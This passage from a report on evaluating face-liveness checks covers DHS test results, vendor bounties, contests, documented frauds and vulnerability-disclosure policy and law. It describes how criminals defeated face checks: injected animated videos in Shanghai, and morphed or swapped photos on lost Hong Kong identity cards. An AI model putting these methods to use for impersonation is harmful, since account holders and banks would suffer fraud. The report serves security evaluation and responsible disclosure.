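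DHS published the figures under aliases, and several vendors then revealed which system was theirs. Three of the best had these results:

| Vendor | Type | Fakes accepted | Genuine users rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identy.io | Active | 0% | 3.4% on Android, 6% on iPhones |
| Idemia Public Security | Active | 3.3% | 4.8% |
| Paravision | Passive | 1.7% | under 0.5% |

The detailed figures for Identy.io come from its own announcement, *Identy.io achieves zero attack acceptance in DHS RIVR face liveness evaluation* (2026). The company had earlier scored 0% on both error rates in iBeta's Level 1 and 2 tests. In RIVR, its product was again very good at stopping fakes, but on iPhones it rejected more genuine users than the 5% threshold allowed, a problem that had not appeared in the iBeta results.

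RIVR also divided attacks into three classes by cost, from Class A, the simplest, to Class C, which needs specialised equipment. An expensive mask isn't necessarily harder for software to detect than a good print, so a product that stops Class C attacks may still accept cheaper ones. Biometric Update's *Aware active and passive liveness tested in RIVR’s biometric PAD track* reports that Aware's active system stopped every attack in Classes A and B, and its passive system stopped every attack in Class C. Only Identy.io's system had a perfect score overall, so Aware's passive system must have accepted at least one attack from Class A or B.

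#### The previous round

DHS ran the previous round in 2024 as the Remote Identity Validation Technology Demonstration. Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T’s RIVTD biometrics assessment* reports that the demonstration's liveness test involved 660 people, more than 1,200 presentation attacks, and 21 systems. Four systems stopped every attack. The median system missed 2% of the attacks that used screens or printouts, but one missed 88%.

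The active systems often rejected genuine users. The median system accepted them 85% of the time, and the worst 41%. The error rate was 9% for people aged 18 to 45 and 20% for older people. A bank that considered only security could choose a product that turns away one in five of its older customers.

Howard and colleagues, who work for DHS and its contractor SAIC, studied how much these rejection rates depend on the conditions. In September 2024 they photographed 634 volunteers on three models of phone and ran the pictures through nine commercial passive systems, which the vendors had set to reject about 1% of genuine users. In office lighting, with staff guiding the volunteers, seven of the nine systems met the benchmark of a rejection rate below 3% on every phone. Four met it when volunteers followed on-screen instructions by themselves, and only one met it in very dim light. One system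 rejected nobody in the office but 66% of iPhone users in dim light.

This experiment used no fakes, so it doesn't show whether dim light also makes attacks easier. "The Glass Perimeter" found that vendors often relax their checks, and the experiment helps explain why. A product might pass its laboratory test on a strict setting and then run on a lenient one. Publishing the setting with the result would let a bank check whether the product it was buying ran on the setting the laboratory had tested.

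NIST (2023) ran an earlier evaluation of passive software on ordinary two-dimensional images of various fakes. The evaluation tested software alone, so its results don't carry over to phones with depth sensors or other special hardware. Howard and colleagues note that it also did not study lighting or automatic capture.

### Paying strangers to try

A bounty lets attackers choose their own methods, which addresses one of the main weaknesses of a standard test. FaceTec's bounty is the best documented. ID Tech's *FaceTec Doubles Spoof Bounty Payout, Raising It to $200K* traces it to October 2019, when the company offered up to $30,000. The total is now $600,000, split into 15 prizes, one for each of five levels on browsers, Android and iPhones, according to FaceTec's *Liveness Detection Security Report* (2023). The largest prize is $60,000.

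The first three levels cover photographs, videos and increasingly expensive masks. FaceTec invented Levels 4 and 5 for attacks that bypass the camera. Level 4 covers tampering with the encrypted face data, and Level 5 covers injecting video. Entrants must use the company's test environment and attack the latest version. They must supply a video and a detailed method, and the attack must be new and reproducible. The rules mention independent verification, but FaceTec evaluates the claims and pays the winners.

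By 2023 FaceTec had counted about 110,000 attacks and paid two bounties, both in mid-2020 for high-quality videos with a slight blur. The company says it patched the weakness. Its chief executive, Kevin Alan Tussy, said in FindBiometrics' *$100K Biometric Spoof Bounty* that the company had adjusted its decision thresholds. This may well have stopped the two videos, but a stricter threshold can also reject more genuine users, and FaceTec gives no before-and-after figures. It reported in November 2025 that nobody had claimed a bounty for more than five years.

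That record is encouraging, but the number of attacks makes it look stronger than it is. About 88,000 of them were at Level 1, where anybody can hold up a photograph. Just over 1,000 were at Level 3, which requires an elaborate mask or wax head. Biometric Update's *FaceTec triples scope and payout in Spoof Bounty* gives the company's estimate of 10,000 participants, which works out at roughly eleven attempts each, far fewer than the DEF CON team made on its hardest target. The confidence calculation doesn't help here either, because nobody knows how skilled the participants were, and 80,000 attempts with poor photographs don't show whether the system would stop a very good mask.

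Tussy argues that test laboratories have a commercial reason to keep their standards low and that official standards change too slowly. He was right in 2020 that the usual tests did not cover injection attacks. But FaceTec also has a commercial interest in this argument, and it has since bought injection tests from two laboratories. In its 2023 report, FaceTec called itself the only company that pays outsiders to find such weaknesses, although Biometric Update's *Onfido launches bug bounty to ensure security of selfie biometrics* reports that Onfido had opened a bounty covering its biometric technology in 2022.

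#### When is a bypass worth reporting?

Unico IDTech, another liveness vendor, runs a public bounty on the HackerOne platform and sets a minimum success rate for some attacks. Under its April 2026 terms, an entrant should report an attack with a photograph if it works more than 1% of the time over 100 attempts, and one with a high-quality mask if it works more than 5% of the time. A replayed video has to succeed with at least three different samples.

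These minimums spare Unico's staff from investigating flukes, but they also exclude some useful attacks. For a photograph to exceed 1% over 100 attempts, it has to succeed at least twice. If its true success rate is 2%, the chance of that is

$$1-0.98^{100}-100(0.02)(0.98)^{99}\approx 60\%$$

A researcher with such a photograph would therefore fall short of the minimum about 40% of the time. A mask that works 4% of the time doesn't qualify, though a thief with 20 independent tries would have a 56% chance of getting in. It would be better to accept any bypass the researcher can repeat, and to pay less for unreliable ones.

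Unico's own team validates the reports. Entrants may not publish until the company has fixed the flaw and given explicit consent, so a finder who gets no consent can't warn anyone else without breaking the terms. (The section on vendor policies covers scope rules and legal protection.)

### Contests

Contest organisers usually set the target and the scoring in advance, so entrants can compare methods on equal terms. The 2022 Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition had a face recognition track, which Adversa AI, the company behind the Elon Musk demonstration, helped to organise. Entrants received pictures of ten celebrities and had to alter each picture so that a model would recognise it as each of the other nine people, which required 90 altered pictures. Scores depended on the model's confidence in the wrong name and on how closely the altered picture resembled the original.

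This black-box test was useful for comparing ways of altering a digital picture, but success didn't put any real account at risk. The pictures went straight to a model set up for the contest, without passing through a camera or liveness check. Good results are therefore better evidence about the methods than about the security of commercial face checks.

Twitter's 2021 contest used a model from a real product, the company's image-cropping algorithm, which predicted where people would look in a picture and cropped the preview around that point. After releasing the code, Twitter invited entrants at DEF CON to demonstrate harms the algorithm could cause. Bogdan Kulynych won the first prize of $3,500 by generating faces and adjusting them until the algorithm scored them higher. The changes tended to make the faces younger, slimmer and lighter-skinned. Another winning entry showed that the algorithm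 favoured Latin script over Arabic.

Kulynych changed the pictures much as an attacker would, but did so to find out what the model favored. An ordinary security bounty would probably have rejected the result because nobody had broken into anything, but it fits the wider definition of a flaw that Cattell and colleagues propose. Publishing it carried little risk because it didn't help anybody get into an account, and Twitter had already begun to replace automatic cropping with full pictures.

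Other contests invite defences. Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective* mentions a 2025 competition on detecting fake identity cards. The vendor Incode won the track on general protection, but the organisers concluded that such fakes are still hard to detect.

### Who learns from a failure

When a product fails a private laboratory test, the vendor can fix it and submit it again, but a bank that already uses the failed version may not be told about the failure. The laboratory is in the best position to notice that one mask fools five vendors' products, though its contracts may prevent it from telling the other four what it learned from testing the first. It could at least publish how many products each broad type of fake fooled that year, without naming the products.

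With a bounty, the vendor also learns of the attack first, and the finder often has to stay silent. FaceTec deserves credit for disclosing its two payouts and the kind of video involved. It could make its five years without a payout more convincing by publishing how many claims it received and why it rejected them. Without that information, outsiders can't tell whether nobody beat the product or the vendor applied the rules strictly.

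Contests often target a model that is not protecting anyone or that its owner is already replacing, so organisers have less reason to hide a failure. Other researchers can therefore learn more from contests than from standard tests or bounties, but a bank can learn very little from them about which product to buy.

The DHS evaluations are the most useful to that bank. The published results show that some products accepted even the simplest fakes, but they identify products only by alias. Vendors with good results have a reason to reveal their aliases, and Identy.io, Idemia, Paravision and Aware have together identified five of the 18 liveness systems. Paravision advises customers to ask vendors whether they took part and under which alias. The advice is sound, although Paravision benefits from it because it had the best passive system. A bank can make the answer a condition of the contract,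 and an agency that buys face checks with public money could require vendors to publish it.

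## Records of real attacks

A bank that has chosen a well-tested face check still needs to know which attacks to expect. Criminals want money for as little effort as possible, so their attacks may differ from those of researchers, who attack whatever seems interesting or important. Court cases, police statements and incident databases give some evidence of what criminals do, but only those who were caught.

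### The Shanghai tax invoices

The best-documented case is a tax fraud in Shanghai, which MITRE's ATLAS catalogue lists as AML.CS0004. Prosecutors named two people, Wu and Zhou, who had been operating since 2018. They sold false tax invoices through a shell company, which required getting past the face check on a government platform.

South China Morning Post's *Chinese government-run facial recognition system hacked by tax fraudsters* describes how two fraudsters got past the system. The pair bought high-definition photographs and identity details on an online black market, then used an app to turn the photographs into videos in which the faces nodded, blinked and opened their mouths. A modified phone sent the platform a video in place of its camera's picture, which makes this an injection attack. PromptRiskDB's copy of the ATLAS record lists cheap customised phones and software that the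 attackers obtained from others, but no step in which anyone trained a substitute model or calculated a pattern. The face matcher may have worked correctly, since the video showed the person whose identity the pair were using.

The usual figures for the loss are misleading. The Post's figure of $76.2 million, or 500 million yuan, is the face value of the false invoices, and the tax at stake is only a fraction of that. If buyers could wrongly reclaim 13% of each invoice, for example, the treasury would lose at most 65 million yuan, or about $10 million. The Post reported that the group itself made "millions of yuan". But AVID (2023), a public database of AI vulnerabilities that includes the ATLAS case, reports that the pair fraudulently collected $77 million.

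Prosecutors pursuing a very large invoice fraud found an operation for getting past face checks. They said the same people had helped others get past checks in government, security, payment and consumer apps. *Fraudulent use of people's personal identification in Hongkou* (Zhu) reports that a court jailed two people and fined them up to 70,000 yuan (about $10,800). The offence was infringing citizens' personal information, according to *虹口检察院通报侵犯公民个人信息犯罪新类型案件* (Yuan, 2021), which draws on a briefing by the prosecutors, so a search of court records for hacking or tax fraud could easily miss the case.

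The weakness went well beyond one tax office. AVID's entry names the tax office's service but leaves the developer's name blank, so the developer's other customers couldn't learn from the entry that their own checks might be at risk.

### Cheap videos and lost identity cards

Other Chinese cases suggest that criminals can buy the parts of this kind of attack separately. In April 2021, police in Hefei arrested a gang that turned photographs of faces into videos, which its customers used to register phone cards. Xinhua's *多地现“变脸”诈骗案* (2022) reports that one suspect put the price at 2 to 10 yuan a video. Separate dealers sold sets of photographs, each containing a selfie and both sides of the victim's identity card. A court in Guangzhou has also convicted people who sold personal data for fake face-verification videos, according to BTW Media's *How criminals used AI face apps to swindle users*.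 At the Hefei prices, videos of 1,000 people would cost at most 10,000 yuan, or about 1,000 yuan per account if only 1% of them worked.

In April 2025, Hong Kong police arrested eight people accused of deceiving banks' online identity checks. When somebody opens an account online, the bank compares a selfie with the photograph on the applicant's identity card. The suspects allegedly altered the photographs on at least 21 cards that their owners had reported lost, then sent the banks matching selfies of a member of the gang. A liveness check could not have stopped the scheme, because each selfie showed a real person.

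AI Incident Database's *Report 5174* (2025), a copy of the South China Morning Post's *8 arrested over running Hong Kong scam ring* (2025), reports that the gang made 44 applications, 30 of which succeeded. In half of the successful applications, the gang had used AI to blend the scammer's face with the cardholder's to make a morph. In the other half, it had replaced the cardholder's photograph with the scammer's. Police didn't say how many times each method failed, so it isn't clear whether the morphs helped. The gang used the accounts for loans and card purchases worth HK$860,000.

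Both methods worked because the banks had no official picture to compare with the card. "They have no way to verify all Hongkongers' faces," Francis Fong of the Hong Kong Information Technology Federation told the South China Morning Post. The remedy is therefore separate from the face matcher. *Measures to tackle identity theft of members of public*, the Hong Kong government's June 2026 reply to a legislator, describes a check that reads the card's chip and compares it with immigration records. Banks were to begin testing it for remote account opening within the year. Police had publicly described the gang's method two days after the arrests, more than a year before the banks had this defence. The check will cover only customers registered with the government's identity app.

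The same reply describes a second group, which police broke up in October 2025. It used altered cards to open 19 accounts and apply for loans and credit cards, involving about HK$220,000. Police also arrested people whose accounts had handled more than HK$190 million in criminal proceeds. That larger sum, which featured in press reports, is the amount laundered rather than the amount obtained using the altered photographs. The South China Morning Post reports that this group was active between September 2024 and April 2025. The two Hong Kong cases may therefore overlap, and adding their totals could count some accounts twice.

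A Brazilian case in May 2025 was larger, but there is less public evidence about it. Federal police accused a group of breaking into accounts on gov.br, the government's login service. Souza Júnior (2025), in *O novo estágio da criminalidade cibernética no Brasil*, a newspaper column by a security consultant, puts the number of accounts at about 3,000 and lists deepfakes, simulated videos and very realistic masks among the methods. Jornal Empresas & Negócios (2025) reports that artificial blinks, smiles and head turns got past liveness detection, and that the criminals used the stolen identities to take out loans through the social security app. Neither source gives the number of accounts opened by each method. According to Brownpipe, police had five temporary arrest warrants and 16 search warrants. These were therefore early-stage allegations, whereas the Shanghai case had ended in convictions.

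### What the databases count

For *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity*, the report of the CSET and Stanford workshop, Musser and colleagues counted the recorded incidents that matched the attacks academics study. As of September 2022, they found one such real attack among the 15 cases in ATLAS, in which users fed abusive messages to Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms involving AI, labelled only four incidents as deliberate, and one of those, the manipulation of an image search, matched. Both attacks poisoned training data, and neither involved a face check or an adversarial example.

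The tax fraud has a lower ATLAS number than Tay, so it was probably already in the catalogue, and Musser and colleagues evidently didn't count it as a match. AVID classes it as an adversarial example. That label fits poorly, because the fraudsters replaced the camera's picture rather than calculating a change to fool the model. Accepting the looser label would double the ATLAS count from one to two, so the count depends heavily on how a single case is classified.

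Both collections have grown since. ATLAS had 33 case studies in October 2025, according to MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025). *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) puts the AI Incident Database at 1,366 incidents as of March 2026, drawn from 5,499 reports. This growth doesn't measure attacks on face checks, because ATLAS mixes crimes with exercises and, as *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) points out, the incident database also covers harms such as discrimination and misinformation.

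A recount would probably find at least one match involving faces, because biometrics researchers have long studied morphs and the Hong Kong gang used them in half of its successes. That would change the total only if biometrics research counts, since Musser and colleagues were comparing incidents with research in adversarial machine learning, a neighbouring field.

MITRE (2026) has added an evidence filter to ATLAS, so readers can separate "realized" techniques, which have been seen in real attacks, from those that have only been demonstrated. One incident is enough for the "realized" grade, so it doesn't distinguish a technique used once from one that gangs use every day.

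### What vendors count

Companies that sell face checks and security software see attacks that never reach a court, but their numbers measure different things. FaceTec's bounty total counts attempts the company invited, and Trend Micro's monitoring of criminal forums recorded advertisements rather than attacks.

iProov's case in ATLAS was a test by its own staff, but in PromptRiskDB's copy of the record the last step is "Financial Harm", the same heading that closes the tax fraud. The text beneath it explains only that the researchers could have harmed the victim. A reader who counted headings would count one real loss and one imaginary one as equals.

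Vendors can also count the attacks their products block. These counts could give early warning of a new method, but they need a baseline. A vendor that blocked 10 injected videos one year and 40 the next could truthfully announce a 300% increase. The rise might come from new customers or a better detector rather than a change in criminals' behavior. The counts also don't measure losses, and they leave out the attacks the vendor failed to notice, which matter most to a bank.

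### Did the criminals learn from publications?

Several people had published attacks on liveness checks before the Shanghai fraud began. In March 2015 the journalist Dan Moren logged in to his own bank account by holding his phone's camera up to a video of himself blinking. He described the attack in Popular Science's *Face Recognition Security, Even With A ‘Blink Test,’ Is Easy To Trick*, and Biometric Update's *Can facial recognition systems be spoofed using high quality video?* repeated the method for the industry.

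*Virtual U* (Xu, Price and colleagues, August 2016) showed that an attacker did not need a video of the victim. The researchers built three-dimensional models of volunteers' faces from photographs on social networks and animated them to blink or smile. The models passed four of the five systems they tried, with success rates of 55% to 85%, as ID Tech Wire reported. The tax fraud began about two years later.

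Given that order of events, the fraudsters could have read the paper, but the published accounts of the case show no link. The techniques also differ. Xu and colleagues built 3D models, while the fraudsters used an app and replaced the phone's camera feed. Better evidence of a link would be a suspect's statement, a copy of the paper on a seized computer, or code that matched the researchers' code.

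Criminals have sometimes been ahead of researchers. *Biometric Authentication Under Threat* (Chen, Ma and Ma, 2019), a paper by Tencent researchers on attacking liveness detection, was published on 29 July 2019, when the Shanghai pair had been at work for at least seven months. iProov's exercise with a virtual camera took place in 2024, about six years after the pair started doing much the same thing for money.

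In Hong Kong's first detected case of face-swapping fraud, a gang used stolen identity cards to open 54 bank accounts and submit up to 90 loan applications between September 2022 and July 2023. Lenders granted four of the loans, worth HK$200,000 (The Standard's *Six arrested for defrauding HK200000 using deepfake face swap program*). Police told the South China Morning Post that at least 20 applications involved AI-generated faces. A timeline in *安全摄像头的探索与实践*, a set of slides on secure cameras (Zhang, 2024), shows face-swapping tools spreading in 2018 and the popular tool DeepFaceLab becoming open source in 2020. The gang therefore started roughly four years after such tools spread.

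This case depended more clearly on earlier work, because the gang used an existing face-swapping program, though the accounts don't identify it. People also use such programs for films and jokes, so releasing one is different from publishing a method for defeating a bank's liveness check. The records are much stronger evidence that criminals benefit from easy-to-use image software than that they study attack papers.

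These intervals are uncertain because they are measured to the earliest criminal use that police discovered. Hong Kong's security chief called the 2023 case the first detected one, according to The Standard's *Hong Kong sees three deepfake video scams since last year* (2024). An earlier, undetected crime would shorten the gap between publication and use, or mean that use came first.

### The attacks nobody records

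A victim often can't tell how a face check failed. A Beijing resident named Li lost 430,000 yuan in June 2021 after a caller posing as a police officer persuaded her to move money to a new account. Caixin's *The Heated Fight Against Facial Recognition Scams* (2022) reports that the bank was supposed to verify the later transfer by facial recognition. Li could not see what picture the bank had accepted.

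Officials may not keep the information either. The Hong Kong government told the legislator that police have no breakdown of the methods fraudsters use to misuse identities. The Shanghai prosecutors reported 38 prosecutions for misuse of personal information since 2019, but that total combines cases involving fake faces with ordinary sales of data.

Musser and colleagues warn that ATLAS probably severely undercounts attacks, because companies fear publicity. They add that many security teams lack the machine learning knowledge to recognise an attack on a model, and that some organisations may prefer not to look. The AI Incident Database relies on public reports, and its entry for the Hong Kong gang is based on a single newspaper article. The entry might not exist if police hadn't held a briefing or the newspaper had given the story less space.

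None of the face-check crimes described here involved calculated glasses or a similar pattern. Criminals have little reason to bother with them while a 10-yuan video or an edited identity card works. But their absence from the records is weak evidence that nobody uses them. Suppose that banks notice half of all successful attacks, identify the method in a fifth of those, and let a tenth of those become public. Then one attack in 100 reaches a database, and if criminals had used such glasses successfully 100 times, the chance of finding no record at all would be

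$$0.99^{100}\approx 37\%$$

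## Vendor policies, reporting channels and legal protection

Banks often can't tell how a fraudster got past a face check, so they depend on researchers to find and report the flaws. Before reporting a flaw, a researcher needs to know where to send the report, whether the vendor will accept it, and whether the vendor might sue. A vulnerability disclosure policy should make all of this clear, but many vendors don't have one, and most existing policies don't mention attacks on trained models.

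### What 264 vendors published

Piao, Li and Woods of the University of Edinburgh looked up the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors for their paper *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*. They took the vendors from the market research company Gartner's lists for nine kinds of AI product, such as coding assistants and data science platforms. For each vendor they searched a directory of security contact files, three bounty platforms and the web, then checked the vendor's own site.

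The researchers found no way to report a flaw to 96 of the vendors (36%). Another 21 (8%) gave only a contact address, 16% had a policy but paid nothing, and 40% ran a bounty. The researchers may have missed some channels, though a finder with less time would probably miss them too. Only 48 vendors (18%) mentioned AI flaws in their policies. Companies that supply AI models did best: 48% mentioned AI flaws, and only 8% had no reporting channel, compared with 68% of data science platforms.

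Piao and colleagues sort the vendors into three profiles. They call 46 vendors "proactive" because those vendors tell researchers how they treat AI flaws. Nine of the 46, including Google, Microsoft and Anthropic, actively encourage such reports and explain what they will accept. Another 29 just add AI products or flaws to their existing lists, and eight direct AI reports to a separate channel that pays no reward. The 115 "silent" vendors can receive reports but have not updated their policies for AI. The remaining 103 are called "restrictive", which is misleading because only seven of them had decided to refuse AI reports, and the other 96 are the vendors with no channel.

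When a vendor's policy doesn't mention AI flaws, it is hard to tell whether the vendor will accept reports of them. The policy of Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, doesn't mention them, yet the company has patched one that let an attacker run code on a user's computer. Another 49 vendors with no mention of AI flaws in their policies use bounty platforms whose forms offer AI categories, so a researcher can file a report without knowing whether the vendor will consider it valid.

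The figures are also becoming outdated, since the researchers' data end in August 2025 and at least 20 vendors changed their AI rules in 2024 alone. Vendors were slow to cover AI attacks at first. Academics published the first model extraction attack, which copies a model by querying it, in 2016, but no vendor put such attacks in scope until Google and Microsoft did in 2023.

### Which flaws are in scope?

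The survey's percentages for particular types of flaw look much more solid than they are. Most policies don't mention any of these types, so each percentage comes from a handful of mentions:

| How the policy describes the flaw | In scope | Out of scope | Share in scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to other people's data | 9 | 0 | 100% |
| Actions without authorisation | 8 | 0 | 100% |
| Failure of authentication | 2 | 0 | 100% |
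| Model extraction | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Data poisoning | 6 | 1 | 86% |
| Adversarial examples | 4 | 1 | 80% |
| Prompt injection (instructions hidden in a language model's input) | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
| Jailbreaking (getting a chatbot to ignore its safety rules) | 3 | 8 | 27% |
| Hallucination (false statements by a chatbot) | 1 | 6 | 14% |

The 80% for adversarial examples is four mentions out of five, and one more refusal would have lowered it to 67%. Nearly all the vendors had taken no position, so the figure doesn't mean that four in five would accept a report about patterned glasses.

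The overall pattern in the table is more reliable than any single row. Vendors nearly always accept flaws that their policies define by the security goal defeated (29 of 32 mentions, or 91%). They are much less consistent about flaws defined by the attacker's technique or by what a chatbot produces. A researcher who has fooled a face login should therefore describe the result, such as "Anyone with a photograph of your customer can open the customer's account," which is a failure of authentication. The same flaw might be reported as "A printed pattern makes your matcher return the wrong name," but the vendor may then argue about whether models are supposed to make mistakes.

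The vendors' reasons for refusing reports about AI systems suggest what else to include. Eight vendors wanted more evidence of a security impact, seven regarded the behaviour as normal for a model, and five objected that the result wasn't reproducible. A facial recognition vendor could raise all three objections to a report of a mask that works only one time in ten. A good report would answer them with the number of attempts, the match threshold and a recording of the account being opened. Google excludes jailbreaks partly because they affect only the user's own session. That reason doesn't apply to face logins, because an impostor gets into somebody else's account.

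A vendor's definitions can also exclude some attacks. Microsoft describes an adversarial input as one that produces a "deterministic, but highly unexpected output". A strict reading could exclude Sharif and colleagues' glasses, which worked in about 88% of photographs for some wearers, and most other attacks that have to pass through a camera. Microsoft seems to be less strict in practice, since it assigned a CVE number to the infrared-screen attack on Windows Hello and released a patch.

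The survey found 33 bounty programs with public information on rewards for AI flaws. Twenty paid the same as for ordinary flaws of equal severity, nine generally paid more and four paid less.

#### Where the face vendors are

None of the nine product categories covers biometrics or machine vision. A specialist such as FaceTec or iProov could be in the sample only if it also sold a product that Gartner lists in one of those categories, so the 36% is not an estimate for such specialists.

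The survey includes several large companies that sell products with face recognition. Microsoft and Google are among the nine most supportive vendors. Apple and Amazon list AI products or flaws without much explanation, and Samsung and Huawei are silent. These profiles concern AI flaws in general, so Samsung's silence doesn't mean it would reject a report that a photograph can unlock one of its phones.

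Specialists that run spoof bounties, such as Unico and FaceTec, specify what they accept much more precisely, by listing the kinds of fake. But a researcher who fools a bank's app with a mask may not qualify for FaceTec's prize. The app may contain an older version of FaceTec's software, but the finding matters more to customers than a result in a test environment.

### One pattern, three companies

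Patterned glasses that fool three companies' matchers, the example from the discussion of software bugs, are a good test of the reporting channels. If the three companies were typical of the 264 vendors and independent of each other, the chance that all of them had a channel would be

$$\left(\frac{168}{264}\right)^3\approx 26\%$$

About three times in four, the researcher would find at least one company with no published place to send the report. For example, the first company might run a bounty, the second might have its own web form and the third might publish no contact.

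The researcher has to describe the same glasses differently for each company. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 reporting systems run by AI developers, security organisations and incident databases. Their forms had 7 to 53 fields. Only three of the systems let the finder stay anonymous. Only CERT/CC and Google asked whether the finder had already published the flaw or was about to, although recipients said they need this information to decide what is urgent. The study also found little evidence that AI developers share reports with competitors. The first company could therefore repair its own matcher without the other two learning of the flaw.

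When a flaw affects three face recognition vendors, one vendor's terms might discourage the researcher from telling the other two. Anthropic asks finders in its disclosure policy not to reveal a flaw to the public or a third party without notice from the company, according to Johnson (2026), in *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*. Anthropic says it only wants to coordinate the timing. A face recognition vendor with a similar clause could still object when it learned that its rivals had received the same report. The researcher would do better to read all three vendors' terms first and notify the companies on the same day.

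A bug bounty platform makes the first report easier, but the report goes only to one company's programme. The AI categories that HackerOne and Bugcrowd have added to their forms come from a list of the ten main risks of language model applications. None of them is a good fit for an attack that uses printed glasses to fool facial recognition.

Some vendors pass reports on, and GitHub, which hosts software projects, has a sensible rule for doing so. Before it gives an affected third party the details of a flaw, it tells the finder and gets the third party's commitment not to sue. It reveals the finder's name only with written permission. A bank could use the same rule when it forwards a report to the company that made its facial recognition system.

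#### Through CERT/CC

CERT/CC is the best route to the third company, because it accepts reports about any vendor's product and handles the search for a contact. Finders submit reports through VINCE, the Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment, and can remain anonymous. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* describes how CERT/CC handles AI reports. Staff from CERT/CC and the university's AI incident team review each report. If they think it justifies the effort, they arrange disclosure with the affected developers, vendors and integrators (companies that build the component into other products). They can also assign CVE numbers and publish a note.

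The banks that use the three matchers might then hear about the glasses too. Lauren McIlvenny of the incident team points out that a person who finds a flaw in one product usually doesn't check whether other vendors have it. CERT/CC can ask the other vendors. It probably can't check for the flaw itself, since it would need access to each company's matcher, and it can't make a company test the glasses or reply.

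#### A shared form

FLARE-AI, an open-source reporting system that Longpre and colleagues introduced in 2026, is meant to save people who find flaws from filling in repeated forms. It developed from a 2025 paper that proposed a standard report, a central body to pass it on, bounties that cover safety as well as security, and a promise from developers not to sue researchers who follow published rules. Shayne Longpre and Ruth Appel, two of its 34 authors, summarised the proposals for Stanford CRFM. The standard report would identify the system, give the time of the test, explain how to reproduce the flaw and name the policy it violates. For flaws in a model's output, it would also include how often the bad output occurs, a requirement that many published bypasses of face checks would not meet.

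A FLARE-AI report begins with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves sexual images of children. A yes to the last question stops the ordinary process and directs the person to the proper authorities, because even possessing the evidence can be a crime. The answers to the first two determine which questions come next. For the glasses, the researcher would answer no to the first and yes to the second, and would then see questions about attackers.

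FLARE-AI's form requires only six fields, though a thorough report can fill up to 30. The system then produces a file that both people and software can read. The researcher can download the file without sending it, or choose recipients from a list of developers, agencies, coordinators and databases. FLARE-AI sends the report by email or directly into the recipient's system, and doesn't keep a central copy. VINCE is one of the available routes, so the same form can start the CERT/CC process described above.

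The software's weak point for facial recognition is its list of recipients. Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and NVIDIA, but no biometrics specialist. When a report names a known model, the software automatically adds the model's developer as a recipient. A small company that licenses a liveness check to banks may well be missing from the list, and the finder would then still depend on CERT/CC to track it down.

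Sending reports more widely also tells more people about an unrepaired flaw. The researchers chose not to store reports, partly because collecting them in one place could attract attackers. But some possible recipients, such as the AI Incident Database, exist to make reports public. A finder who has agreed to an embargo should wait until it ends before reporting to them.

There is no evidence yet that FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster repairs, and Longpre and colleagues leave measuring reporting rates and response times to future work. Security researchers tried early versions by reporting real flaws they had found, and their complaints led to clearer terms and more "unknown" options.

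### What the law allows

The main US law on computer crime, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, forbids accessing a computer without authorisation. In May 2022 the Justice Department directed federal prosecutors not to bring charges under it for good-faith security research. The department's *Department of Justice Announces New Policy for Charging Cases* defines such research as testing solely to investigate or correct a security flaw, in a way designed to avoid harm, and using the results mainly to make such products or their users safer. Breaking a website's terms of service isn't enough by itself for a federal charge. Morrison Foerster's *Justice Department Revises Cyber Crime Charging Policy to Shield Good-Faith Security Research* connects parts of the policy with *Van Buren v. United States*, a 2021 Supreme Court decision that narrowed the meaning of exceeding authorised access.

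The department still wants to prosecute people who knowingly enter a part of a computer that is closed to them, such as another user's email, so the choice of account is very important when testing a face login. Li and colleagues used only volunteers' accounts. A researcher who broke into a stranger's account to make the same point would be much closer to the conduct that prosecutors may still charge, even with good intentions.

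Mondaq's *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy* notes that the policy doesn't affect civil claims under the Act, so a vendor can still sue. The policy also doesn't cover other laws, which may matter if a test involves an altered identity document. Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, told Johnson that it "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". That matters less for research on face spoofing, which is plainly a security flaw, than for a study of whether a matcher rejects older customers more often.

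#### Copyright and contracts

Copyright law becomes relevant when a researcher takes a product apart. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, including software. Every three years the Librarian of Congress adopts temporary exemptions on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, and one of them covers good-faith security research.

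In the 2024 round, researchers and companies asked for a further exemption for studying bias and other undesirable outputs in AI systems. They said that providers of online services such as ChatGPT could obstruct this research by suspending accounts, limiting the number of queries and filtering what users entered. The U.S. Copyright Office (2024) supported the research but recommended against the exemption. It concluded that the providers' terms of service and their enforcement restricted the research, and that section 1201 probably didn't apply. An exemption from copyright law would have left those terms in place. The Librarian accepted the advice in full (U.S. Copyright Office, *Final Rule Published in Ninth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding*, 2024).

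The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* welcomes the decision for clarifying that common AI research techniques don't violate section 1201. That reading is slightly generous, since the Office called a violation unlikely and repeatedly tied its findings to the evidence before it. The Office also limited its analysis to generative AI on online services, because the applicants gave no examples of obstructed research on other systems.

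The same reasoning probably applies to a cloud face service. A researcher who sends it a deepfake and receives a score is using the same interface as every customer, but someone who decrypts the face software inside a phone app would have to rely on the security research exemption. That exemption seems safe for now. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026), the Register intends to recommend renewing every current exemption until October 2030, except the one for medical device repair. Supporters of new exemptions have until 7 December 2026 to submit their evidence, and the Office had invited AI researchers to try again if they could show that section 1201 was the obstacle.

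For tests of cloud services, the contract is often the more serious problem. A vendor that dislikes a study can close the researcher's account without going to court. Losing access also prevents the researcher from checking whether a later fix works.

#### Other people's faces

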